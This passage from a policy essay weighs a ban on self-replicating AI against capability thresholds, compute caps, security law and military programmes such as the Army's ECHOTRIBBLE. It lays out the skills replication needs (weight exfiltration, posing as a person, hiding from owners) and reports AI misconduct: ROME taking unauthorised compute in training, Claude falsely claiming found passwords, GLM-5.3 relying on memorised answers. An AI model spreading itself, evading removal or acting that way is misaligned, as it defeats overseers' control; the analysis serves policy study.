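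New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's model. It requires developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. If a system can make further copies of itself within hours, that difference could matter more than the wording of the threshold.

Under all three regimes, developers write their own thresholds. California at least requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no one has to approve the justification.

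### Companies that move their own thresholds

Critics of the voluntary frameworks complain that a company facing an inconvenient threshold can rewrite it. One critic, in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, objected in 2024 that Anthropic had downgraded the replication trigger without explaining why. Anthropic did give a reason in its changelog, but only as a conclusion, with no published analysis to support it. The company has also conceded that it replaced the autonomy tasks named in its first policy before updating the policy.

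The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), argues that the 2026 rewrite of the policy broke promises people had relied on, which makes future coordination harder, both with Anthropic and between companies and governments. He still credits the policy with leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and with getting the idea into California and New York law.

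Some of the rewriting happened because thresholds are hard to apply. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". But the company has also narrowed what a threshold obliges it to do. It now commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has a significant lead and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its competitors have strong safety measures and it has not matched them. The commitment does not cover a close race in which a competitor lacks strong safety measures.

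Anthropic remains free to stop anyway. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. The pause is evidence against the cynical view that such companies will never give up a release. It doesn't replace a rule, because a company that chooses to pause can also choose when to resume.

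The scientists who drew the Beijing red lines proposed using capability thresholds at a meeting in Venice in September 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) would have developers show their national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as the ban on unapproved replication. States would set "early-warning thresholds" at levels of ability that suggest a model is getting close to a red line. A model below these thresholds would need only limited testing, while the developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument meant to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors would check the safety case, and states could also require outside experts to approve it before any further training or deployment.

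A company could then not move a threshold without someone else's agreement. The Venice proposal would also shift the burden of proof from regulators, who today would have to show that a model is dangerous, to developers, who would have to wait if they could not show their model was safe. The signatories wanted monitoring to continue after release, and they repeated their Beijing proposal to tie market access to compliance. This would also answer Anthropic's worry about competition, since a rule that binds every developer does not penalise the one that pauses. Anthropic itself recommends that third parties decide which developers must make safety arguments and whether those arguments are good enough.

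The weak point of capability thresholds is the safety case. IDAIS concedes that testing gives only a coarse understanding of a model, and nobody has yet shown how to prove quantitatively that a capable agent will not copy itself. If regulators accepted weak safety cases, companies would again be setting their own limits. Requiring strong ones would prevent a developer from releasing a model that replicated readily in tests, so the threshold would have much the same effect as a ban.

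## The case that a replication ban aims at the wrong target

People who want a ban and people who prefer thresholds both assume that replication should have its own rule. Some AI safety researchers doubt this because they expect any sufficiently capable system to be able to copy itself, whatever its developers trained it for, so they want limits on AI training in general. Several security experts also doubt it, because they see a replicating model as malware with a new component, which would make existing law and ordinary security practice the right tools.

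### A limit on training as a whole

The most detailed plan for broader limits is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) and presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). It would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, and defines the term as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

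The MIRI researchers would have preferred to limit what a trained system can do, as the Beijing scientists wanted. They decided against it because "no one has the technical ability to confidently predict" a model's abilities before training. Testers can measure what a finished model can do, but by then somebody could steal its weights. The treaty therefore limits the computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

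| Training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited above 10²³ FLOP |

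The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, so the cap is below the amount of compute developers were already using. People could keep using existing models.

To enforce a cap on computation, governments have to know where the chips are. Under the treaty, any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility, where inspectors could check how it was being used. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore reach the range that needs approval, but reaching the prohibited range would be impractical. States would also track new chips from the factory onwards, which looks feasible because few companies can make them.

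The third mechanism restricts research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and sixteen unmonitored chips could train it in a week. The treaty would therefore restrict work on more efficient training methods, better AI chips, and ways to spread training across many small sites. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Governments would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers. According to the draft, the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff.

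A country that broke these rules would face sanctions first and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on its AI facilities. The same would apply to countries that had never joined.

Jeffrey Ladish also favours a broad agreement, although he directs Palisade, which ran the replication tests by Air and colleagues. Labenz reports in *All Compute Is Food* that Ladish believes the only strategy that will work is an international agreement not to set off an intelligence explosion through self-improvement until people understand much better how to control what AI systems want.

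### What a compute cap would miss

The MIRI draft has no article on replication. Its technical body could pause a monitored training run that showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", and it could test models for replication, but nothing requires it to. The draft relies on the idea that the ability to replicate comes with general capability, so limiting general capability also limits replication.

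This makes sense for future frontier models, but not for models that people can already download. The draft's commentary concedes that governments cannot stop people from using weights that developers have already released. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Pan and colleagues' smallest replicator has 14 billion parameters, so fine-tuning a model of that size on a billion tokens would take about 8.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1% of the level at which monitoring starts. Reinforcement learning would take more compute, because the model also has to generate its own practice attempts, but it could use 100 times as much and still stay below that level. The restrictions on methods also don't cover prompting or anything else that doesn't change the weights.

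Chip monitoring would not reliably find the copies either. The open-weight model in Air and colleagues' tests runs on two data-centre processors, far below the limit of 16. A developer could probably comply with every article of the treaty and still release a modest replicator. Scher and colleagues could fairly answer that they wrote the treaty to prevent human extinction and that a modest replicator is a much smaller problem, but a replication ban would at least address that problem.

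### Whether a narrower line could come sooner

Defenders of the ban reply to supporters of a general halt that governments might agree to a narrow rule much sooner. MIRI's researchers admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They also list its drawbacks, including the loss of useful AI capabilities and of the American lead in the technology. A ban on unapproved copying would require giving up much less, since companies could go on training larger models.

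MIRI's own sketch of how the world might reach a full treaty also begins with limited commitments. The United States and China would first declare that they will not use AI for certain purposes, and that neither will be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would negotiate the cap on training only in the third stage. The researchers call this a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation, but a prohibition on self-replication would fit easily into its first stage.

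Arms control offers some support for starting with a narrow rule. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect, so it covered only tests that the negotiators could police. It is much less clear that anyone could police a ban on training for replication. The protocol on blinding laser weapons is closer in form to such a ban, since it prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. MIRI's commentary points out that such wording does not stop anyone from making the prohibited thing by accident. A ban on training aimed at replication would have the same gap.

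Starting with a narrow rule could also use up time, and Scher and colleagues argue that a halt gets harder to enforce the longer governments wait, because chips spread and states may build secret facilities. Once a trained model is dangerous in itself, governments would have to police how people use models as well as how they train them. A narrow agreement would help if it got inspectors and diplomats working together, but would do harm if leaders then treated the problem as solved. No government has endorsed the narrow rule either, so the claim that governments would adopt it sooner than a halt is plausible but untested.

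### Malware with a new component

Security experts were generally less impressed by the 2026 replication experiments than AI safety researchers were. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, head of innovation at HIM Business School, said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that Palisade had shown "a worm with a planner attached". Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that the agents had performed fairly standard intrusion tasks. He worried more about criminals using AI agents to speed up familiar attacks.

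Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, told The Guardian that many of Palisade's test environments were like "soft jelly", Futurism reported. He expected far less alarming results in a company with "even a medium level of monitoring". But a replicator doesn't have to attack well-defended companies. Anthropic studied cheap household devices because their owners tend to leave them poorly protected.

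O'Reilly also thought the size of its weights would expose a replicator, since it would have to send about 100 gigabytes through a company's network each time it broke into a new machine. Anthropic partly agrees. Such a worm would leave a noticeable trace and would have to spread more slowly to stay hidden, according to TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says*. A small model is easier to hide but, so far, less capable. In Anthropic's network test, GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete the sequence without help from another model. It is over a terabyte in size and was installing a far smaller model on each device, not itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. O'Reilly's objection is therefore strong for now, at least on company networks. It is weaker on home connections,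 where people download films and games of many gigabytes and nobody monitors the traffic.

Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's October post. Running a small model on cheap TVs "does not a security crisis make", he said in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). The experiment's 15 TV boxes together produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a plan of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes. Martin is right that this is no emergency, but Anthropic was warning about what small models might do within months, and a slow demonstration is little evidence either way. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Geo News that the likelihood of AI models spreading on their own was "not zero, but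 nor is it guaranteed".

Michael Bailey, the Georgia Tech worm researcher, told Engadget that AI would "change the economics between attackers and defenders" by taking over work that people now do to build botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices, but that it would not do anything new. He expects a real AI botnet to install a small program on each device that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. He thinks the right response is what security teams already do, such as patching and isolating devices and setting good passwords.

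Making an attack easier can still greatly increase the harm it does. If a model can do the work that Mirai's creators had to repeat for each type of chip, a smaller group could hijack many more devices. Bailey's account does make security practice look like a good target for policy, though, because a well-protected device resists attackers however their model was trained. Developers cannot offer the same assurance about an open-weight model's safeguards. Chris Canal, who runs the AI evaluation company EquiStamp, told Engadget that "basically any strategy you Google for removing safeguards from a model works".

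But people often neglect good security practice. Even publicly known flaws can go unpatched for months or years, according to HotHardware's *New AI Cyber Worm Thinks Up Its Own Attacks To Infect Computers*. Scher and colleagues reject a purely defensive approach because they expect a period in which AI systems can attack critical infrastructure that nobody has yet hardened.

### What computer-crime law already covers

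Martin, Bailey and O'Reilly were commenting on experiments, not on a proposed ban or on criminal law. But if a replicating model is malware, a good deal of existing law already applies to it. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program that spread much faster than he had intended and disrupted thousands of computers. A jury convicted him under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction and held that prosecutors had to prove only that he intended to gain unauthorised access, not that he intended to cause damage. Under that ruling, somebody who deliberately sent an AI worm into other people's computers and then lost control of it could probably be convicted even if they hadn't intended the damage.

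Defenders of a ban reply that criminal law acts only after release, and a conviction doesn't remove the copies. *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres, Anthropic warns* (Gupta, 2026) reports the company's warning that replicating models would have no central switch-off point. The threat of prosecution also does little to deter people who don't expect to be identified.

This reply is slightly too strong. The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime generally requires its members to criminalise making or distributing programs designed mainly for computer crime, so police can sometimes act before anybody releases one. But prosecutors must show that the maker intended the program to be used for an offence, and the convention exempts authorised testing. A company that trains an agent to manage servers has no such intention. Hacking laws also do not obviously cover an agent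 that earns money honestly and rents its own server. If such an agent spread without anyone telling it to, prosecutors might have nobody to charge.

Security rules can take effect earlier than criminal law, and they don't depend on anybody's intentions. Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act bans easily guessable default passwords on internet-connected devices, and Anthropic cited it as an example of useful regulation. Anthropic also suggested that internet providers notify customers whose devices are infected and limit their access to a short list of safe websites, an approach that worked well against the Mirai botnet. Such measures would lower *R*, the average number of new copies each copy starts, whether a criminal released the system or a developer lost control of it.

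### The facts that would decide it

Much of the dispute turns on a few factual questions:

- Do models learn to replicate from ordinary training in coding and server administration? If so, a ban on training aimed at replication would leave most of the ability in place, as supporters of a general halt expect.
- How small can a model be and still replicate, and can fine-tuning or a better harness get it there? The answer determines whether a compute cap would catch such models, and how long O'Reilly's point about conspicuous weights will hold.
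- On the badly protected devices that people actually own, would copies multiply faster than owners and internet providers removed them? If they would not, Bailey's remedies may be enough.
- Could an inspector tell training for replication from permitted training? States might sign a narrow ban sooner than a general halt, but they would have little reason to trust one that nobody could check.

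## The case for state use of persistent autonomous cyber agents

Some of the governments that would have to sign a replication ban also want software that does much of what the ban would forbid. Armed forces and intelligence services break into foreign networks as part of their job, and they often want to keep their access. The US Army has briefed companies on an AI agent that would copy itself while attacking enemy computers.

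### Why an agent would need to stay, hide and move

Spies often break into a network long before they need anything from it. In February 2024, American security agencies and their allies reported that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese state, had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to disrupt them in a future crisis. China denied involvement. An intruder with access to only one machine is shut out when the owner replaces it, so a long stay generally requires access to several.

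The most valuable networks are often "air-gapped", meaning they have no connection to the internet, so ordinary spy software inside them cannot easily receive orders. Even on a connected network, communicating with the software is risky because defenders look for unexplained outgoing traffic. An agent that carried its own AI model could explore the network, decide what mattered and act without contacting anybody.

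An agent like this is close to what the Beijing scientists wanted to forbid. It can't rely on a distant server, so its copies must run their model inside the target network, on computers whose owners never agreed to it. The better it survives the loss of a machine, the harder it is to remove, even for the service that sent it. An officer would have approved the mission, which changes the mission's legal position but not the agent's abilities.

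### What officials say they need

Officials talk most about speed. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who runs the Army's part of US Cyber Command, said that an AI agent could do in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months (Ceder 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). The figure is Eubank's own, and it concerns analysis rather than break-ins. Lt. Gen. Thomas Hensley of Air Forces Cyber argued that agents now prepare attacks in minutes that used to take months or years, so defences must "move just as fast" (ExecutiveGov, *Air Force Cyber Reveals Plan to Fight Hastening Cyberattacks*).

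The Army's Project Griffin will use AI agents to respond to intrusions on Army networks. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, justified the project by saying that human defenders could not keep up with thousands of autonomous attacks at once, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. The Army took proposals for one week, received 108, and planned to award two contracts on 16 October 2026. Pugh said the agents will work with a human operator at first and perhaps alone later, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. He acknowledged that this raises policy and legal questions.

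According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), Pugh also argued that "bad actors" might use the technology whatever the rules, so American operators have to stay ahead of them. He has a point, because a rival could build an attacking agent without access to an American company's best model. The best open models are less than a year behind the frontier, according to Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking*.

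Some military systems may also have to defend themselves while cut off from human help. In 2019 a NATO research group argued that enemy software would get into equipment on a contested battlefield, where human security staff could not reach the equipment quickly. The group proposed "mobile" defensive agents that could hunt hostile software on their own.

These are good reasons to want fast, autonomous agents, but weaker reasons to want agents that copy themselves. The Army administers its own network, so it can install a defensive agent on every machine, including vehicles before they leave base, and delete it later. An American replicator would also be an unsafe way to stop a Chinese one. In 2003, the Welchia worm spread across the internet, removing an earlier worm, Blaster, and installing Microsoft's patch, but it generated so much traffic that it disrupted the US Navy and Marine Corps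 intranet. Copying is more clearly useful for attacking a network that the attacker can't reach directly, and defence officials have said much less about that in public.

### From budgets to ECHOTRIBBLE

American spending on military cyber agents is growing quickly, although most published figures do not separate attack from defence. US Cyber Command asked for $5 million for "AI for Cyber Operations" in fiscal 2026 and $138 million in fiscal 2027 (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*). The Army's Task Force Lexington, set up in April 2026, builds agents for particular jobs. DefenseScoop reported that seventeen of the task force's agent teams already search the defence department's network every day.

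DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has worked on autonomous cyber defence for a decade. In 2016 it held a contest between machines that found and patched flaws without human help, and it offered $29.5 million in prizes for a similar AI contest that ended in 2025. Its CASTLE programme uses reinforcement learning in simulated networks to train agents to defend against intruders who stay for a long time. HACCS, which began in 2017, came closest to replication. DARPA wanted agents that would enter networks infected by a botnet, move around inside them and disable the hostile software. It presented this as a clean-up, and the programme predated today's language models, but the agents would have travelled through third parties' networks.

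The clearest evidence that a state wants self-replication comes from a US Army programme codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, presumably after the fast-breeding tribbles of *Star Trek*. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents that Army Cyber Command circulated to potential contractors. The command wants agents that can find their own way through an enemy's systems and "neutralize" targets there. *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a scenario from a presentation shown to vendors on 24 June. The agent starts on a laptop, finds other possible targets on the same network and creates copies of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC. It should report back as little as possible and destroy itself when it has finished.

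It is less clear what each copy would contain. An iPad could not run the 119-gigabyte model that Air and colleagues copied between servers. It could run a much smaller model, or a small program controlled by a model on the laptop. That program would stop working without the laptop, so it would not be an independent copy. But the Army also wants the tool to work behind air gaps, so any language model the agent depends on would have to run somewhere inside the target network.

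Nobody outside the programme knows whether a working tool exists. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* reported that the Army assessed 65 proposals between 6 and 8 October and kept five. On 12 October, Eubank told a conference that all of his command's work with agents still had a human in the loop, but he was describing the agents it uses today. ECHOTRIBBLE, which the same command helps to run, requires "minimal human oversight", according to its project page, and Eubank asked how the command could "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time".

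### The NSA and GTG-1002

Much less is publicly known about intelligence services. In June 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers at the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying, to help it use the company's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*, the engineers adapt the model to particular uses, but it was unclear whether they or the model had taken part in live operations. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic did not comment.

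The targets are partly a guess. One person close to the arrangement told the *Financial Times* that Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* restated this as operations "presumably against China and Iran". None of these accounts mentions a model that copies itself or remains in a network without supervision.

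The best-documented state-linked misuse is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The company judged with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, had used Claude against about 30 organisations around the world. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in at a few decision points. The group got into only a small number of its targets, partly because Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work. Anthropic is the only source for these figures, and China rejected the accusation.

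Claude, a closed model, stayed on Anthropic's servers and did not copy itself to other computers, so the group lost its agent when the company closed the accounts. A state that had lost a campaign this way would have good reason to prefer an open-weight model on machines that no American company controls. Air and colleagues also expect state-aligned groups to want self-replicating agents, for example to keep their access while defenders are cleaning up. Both claims are inferences from incentives. China's 2019 defence white paper says that "intelligent warfare" is on the horizon, and in 2024 China gave its military a separate Cyberspace Force, but neither is a request for self-replicating software.

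American doctrine favours a permanent presence on foreign networks. In 2018 US Cyber Command adopted "persistent engagement", under which it contests its rivals continuously and as close as possible to where their attacks start. But human operators can do that, and the doctrine did not call for autonomous copies.

### How exemptions work

Existing AI laws would mostly not apply to these programmes. The European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exemption covers any type of organisation, including contractors, but the Act applies again if someone uses the system for a civilian purpose. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes national defence and lets members exclude activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities still comply with international law.

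Arms treaties mainly bind armed forces, so they make exceptions for defence rather than exempting the military. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lets each country hold up to one tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medicine and protection, such as testing gas masks. Countries must declare the few facilities that make these chemicals for those purposes, and inspectors visit them.

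The Biological Weapons Convention also permits protective work, but it has no inspectors to check what a country counts as protective. In 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. The government said this was defensive because the aim was to learn how well such a bomb would work, but some arms-control experts thought it broke the treaty.

An army could make the same claim about AI with some justification. Releasing a self-replicating agent on an isolated network is probably the best test of whether a network's defences would stop one, and Guan and colleagues released their experimental worm on such a network. A limit on quantity would be useless here, since a single file can be copied any number of times. Limiting the number of sites where such work is allowed could still help, as could requiring that the trained weights never leave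 those sites.

### The contractors

A general exemption for national security would apply to many organisations outside government. The Army runs ECHOTRIBBLE through a nonprofit organisation in Augusta, Georgia, and private companies and academic researchers propose and design the software. A company that won a contract might well build a training environment that rewards an agent for reaching another machine and starting a working copy of itself there. A ban with this exemption would allow the contractor to use that environment but prohibit a company without such a contract from using identical code.

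The contractor might also sell security tests to banks. Its engineers could reuse what they had learned in that work or take it to their next employer, and a model trained for the Army could become the starting point for a commercial one. If an inspector found the environment, the contractor would say it belonged to a classified project, and the inspector might have no authority to check. Contractors in every other country that signed could say the same.

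Companies that did not want such work might also find it harder to refuse. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow Claude to be used for "all lawful purposes". The company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government then labelled it a supply-chain risk, TechSpot reported. The NSA's work was exempt from the resulting ban on Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. If a law against replication training exempted the armed forces, training a replicator for them would be a lawful purpose, and a company that objected could rely only on its own terms of service.

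### Stuxnet outside Natanz

Stuxnet is the best-known self-replicating state weapon. The worm sabotaged the equipment that controlled uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially confirmed this. The plant had no internet connection, so the worm had to reach it through removable drives and local networks and be able to operate without further instructions. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009.

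Stuxnet's makers tried to limit its spread and the damage it could do. A copy on a removable drive would delete itself after three infections. The worm was set to stop spreading on a date in June 2012, and its destructive code acted only on a particular arrangement of Siemens equipment. Even so, the security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by the end of September 2010, roughly 40% of them outside Iran. A small Belarusian antivirus firm had discovered the worm that June while investigating a customer's computers that kept restarting.

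Supporters of state use could reasonably call Stuxnet a success. It crossed an air gap by copying itself, and its stray infections did little known damage because its destructive code was so narrowly targeted. But the spread also exposed a secret operation and let anyone study the code.

An AI agent would lack much of the precision that made Stuxnet's stray copies mostly harmless. Stuxnet's makers chose in advance which machines to break and wrote that into the program. The Army wants ECHOTRIBBLE to find targets by itself, with "predefined triggers" to keep it to the right ones. Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security company Abundant, said in comments repeated by Tom's Hardware that if an enemy had hidden its own control software in an American water utility, such an agent might disable the utility on its way through. William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation said that publicly available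 AI lacks the knowledge of the world that lets a 19-year-old Marine recognise when he shouldn't shoot. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that giving autonomous systems a mandate to neutralise threats was "incredibly dangerous".

The Army's answer to stray copies is self-destruction, which would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose an operation creates 1,000 copies, and each has a 99.9% chance of deleting itself, independently of the others. On average one copy survives, and the chance that at least one does is about 63%. The 1996 rules on landmines set much the same standard, allowing no more than one in a thousand remotely scattered anti-personnel mines to still work after 120 days. Unlike a leftover mine, however, a leftover agent could spread by copying itself again. In the test by Air and colleagues, an agent and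 its successors made three new copies on three continents in 2 hours 41 minutes with no human help, though against deliberately weak servers. Because ECHOTRIBBLE is supposed to report as little as possible, its operators might not know that a copy had survived.

### Weapons that states have given up

A government that uses cyber operations to threaten, punish or bargain has to be able to stop them, so an agent it cannot recall is a poor instrument of policy. If a ceasefire begins while copies of the agent are still running on air-gapped networks, they may break it without anyone having decided to. Britain's National Cyber Force said in 2023 that its operations are "accountable, precise and calibrated", which would be hard to claim for an agent that rarely reports back.

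States have given up or restricted weapons for similar reasons. The 1907 Hague Convention on sea mines allows unanchored mines only if they become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, more than two years before the treaty against them, and called their consequences "unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable". The United States gave up little because it still had nuclear weapons. It would also give up fairly little by renouncing self-replicating agents, since it would still have skilled human hackers and supervised agents.

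NotPetya is evidence against relying on this kind of restraint. The American and British governments attribute the 2017 worm to Russian military intelligence. It was aimed at Ukraine but also hit companies around the world, including the Russian state oil company Rosneft. Russia denies responsibility, and the sanctions and indictments that followed did not end its cyberattacks. A government that cares little about damage to others may accept a weapon's tendency to spread.

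The United States is the harder case for a ban because it has the documented programme and its agreement would matter most. A rule could let armed forces run supervised agents and install defensive ones across their own networks, while forbidding agents that copy themselves into anyone else's. Project Griffin could continue under that rule, but ECHOTRIBBLE, as the Army described it to vendors, could not. ECHOTRIBBLE is for now a contest among five proposals, so the Army would lose little by giving it up. Governments agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995, before any army depended on them. A similar agreement on self-replicating agents will be harder to reach once Army Cyber Command has a working tool.

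## Whether the skills for replication come from ordinary commercial training

A company that sells an agent for office work teaches it many of the same skills that an army contractor might teach to build an agent that copies itself. Whether that ordinary training is enough to produce a replicator depends on which skills a replicator needs and whether anyone has a commercial reason to teach them.

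### Who pays for each skill

In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) divided replication into four testable parts: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of the developer's control, installing them on other computers, and staying on those computers for a long time. Each part requires several skills, most of which people already use in paid work.

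| Stage | Skill | Paid work that trains it |
|---|---|---|
| Renting a machine | Handling payments and keeping to a budget | Business agents that buy stock and pay bills |
| Renting a machine | Ordering a server and setting it up | Cloud operations |
| Renting a machine | Passing an identity check by posing as a person | No ordinary use |
| Breaking into a machine | Finding flaws in software | Security testing |
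| Copying the model | Getting weights past the developer's security | No ordinary use, apart from authorised tests of that security |
| Copying the model | Moving very large files and checking that they arrived intact | Machine-learning engineering |
| Starting the copy | Installing drivers and starting a model server | Machine-learning engineering |
| Keeping it running | Restarting a service after a crash or a reboot | Cloud operations |
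| Keeping it running | Hiding from the machine's owner and resisting removal | No ordinary use, apart from authorised security exercises |
| Every stage | Noticing that an approach has failed and trying another | Any long task |

Companies are already testing agents that handle money. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude manage a small automated shop in its office for about a month. An agent running a shop has to pay suppliers without running out of cash, and a copied model that supported itself would have to pay its server bill in much the same way.

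Security testing is also valuable to honest customers. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to its Mythos model, and that they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A model that can find a flaw for a program's owner can also find it for an intruder, and the training exercises for the two uses may be identical.

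Some of this knowledge comes from data that no rule about agent training would cover. Irregular, an AI security company, tested whether GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, could find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Developers use open-source code in both pre-training and later training. Because recalled code helped the model, its scores probably overstate how well it would do on code it had never seen.

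Only a few of the skills for replication have no ordinary commercial use, but a replicator in the real world would probably need at least one of them. An agent doing legitimate business has no reason to pose as a human customer, and no employer wants software that hides from the server's owners. Security firms do practise stealing protected files and avoiding detection, with the client's permission, but this is a small, specialised trade. A developer could leave these skills out of an office agent's training without making the agent worse at its job.

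### The UK institute's component tests

Black and colleagues turned their four parts into RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks. They tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many of the tasks and were improving quickly. The models could already start servers at cloud companies, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up agents that would keep running. Ordinary training should help models keep agents running, because cloud customers pay for services that stay up, but it is much less likely to help them pass identity checks.

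No major AI company is known to train its models to replicate. The rise from under 5% to over 60% that the institute reported in December 2025 therefore most likely came from general training in coding and computer use, which companies were expanding at the time. Better harnesses may also have contributed.

High scores on separate tasks do not show that a model can replicate. UK AISI designed RepliBench to support the conclusion that a model which cannot do all of the tasks probably cannot replicate. It also used simulated payment processors and cloud companies where it could, which left out obstacles such as fraud departments. Even without such obstacles, the chance of failure grows with the number of tasks. Suppose replication takes five tasks, a model has a 60% chance at each, and a single failure ends the attempt. The model then completes all five about 8% of the time. If its chance at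 each task rises to 95%, it completes all five about 77% of the time.

A developer can therefore make a model far better at replication by making it a little more reliable at every task. Customers want that reliability in an agent that books travel or fixes software.

### What went into ROME

Alibaba's agent model ROME is a good test case because its developers published how they trained it. Their technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes an agent for software work and broader tasks such as planning a trip. The training was not aimed at replication, so a ban based on the purpose of training would permit all of it.

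The developers started with a model from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 family and trained it further on more than a million trajectories, which are records of an agent's actions and what it observed after each one. The data covered ordinary code, agent tasks and examples of safe behaviour. Continued pre-training gave the model the basic habits of an agent, and the developers then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

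In reinforcement learning, ROME got only one score at the end of each long attempt, so it was hard to tell which steps had earned it. ROME's developers therefore gave credit to chunks of related steps rather than to individual tokens, and they report that this made training on long tasks more stable.

The same software would run whether the scoring rule checked for a repaired program, a working web server or a second copy of the model. It can manage tens of thousands of isolated practice computers at once and limit each one's network access, although during training ROME still took computing power that nobody had granted it.

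*Let It Flow* reports that ROME scored 24.72% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks that includes system administration and security. ROME also solved 57.40% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair faults in real software. It did better than models of similar size and came close to some with over 100 billion parameters.

Many of the skills Terminal-Bench rewards are in the table of replication skills, including setting up servers, installing awkward software and recovering from errors. ROME still failed about three quarters of the Terminal-Bench tasks, so its training recipe is better evidence of what permitted training contains than of how capable such training had made agents by the end of 2025. None of the developers' stated aims would require the agent to pose as a person or hide from a server's owner.

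### Anthropic's tests of October 2026

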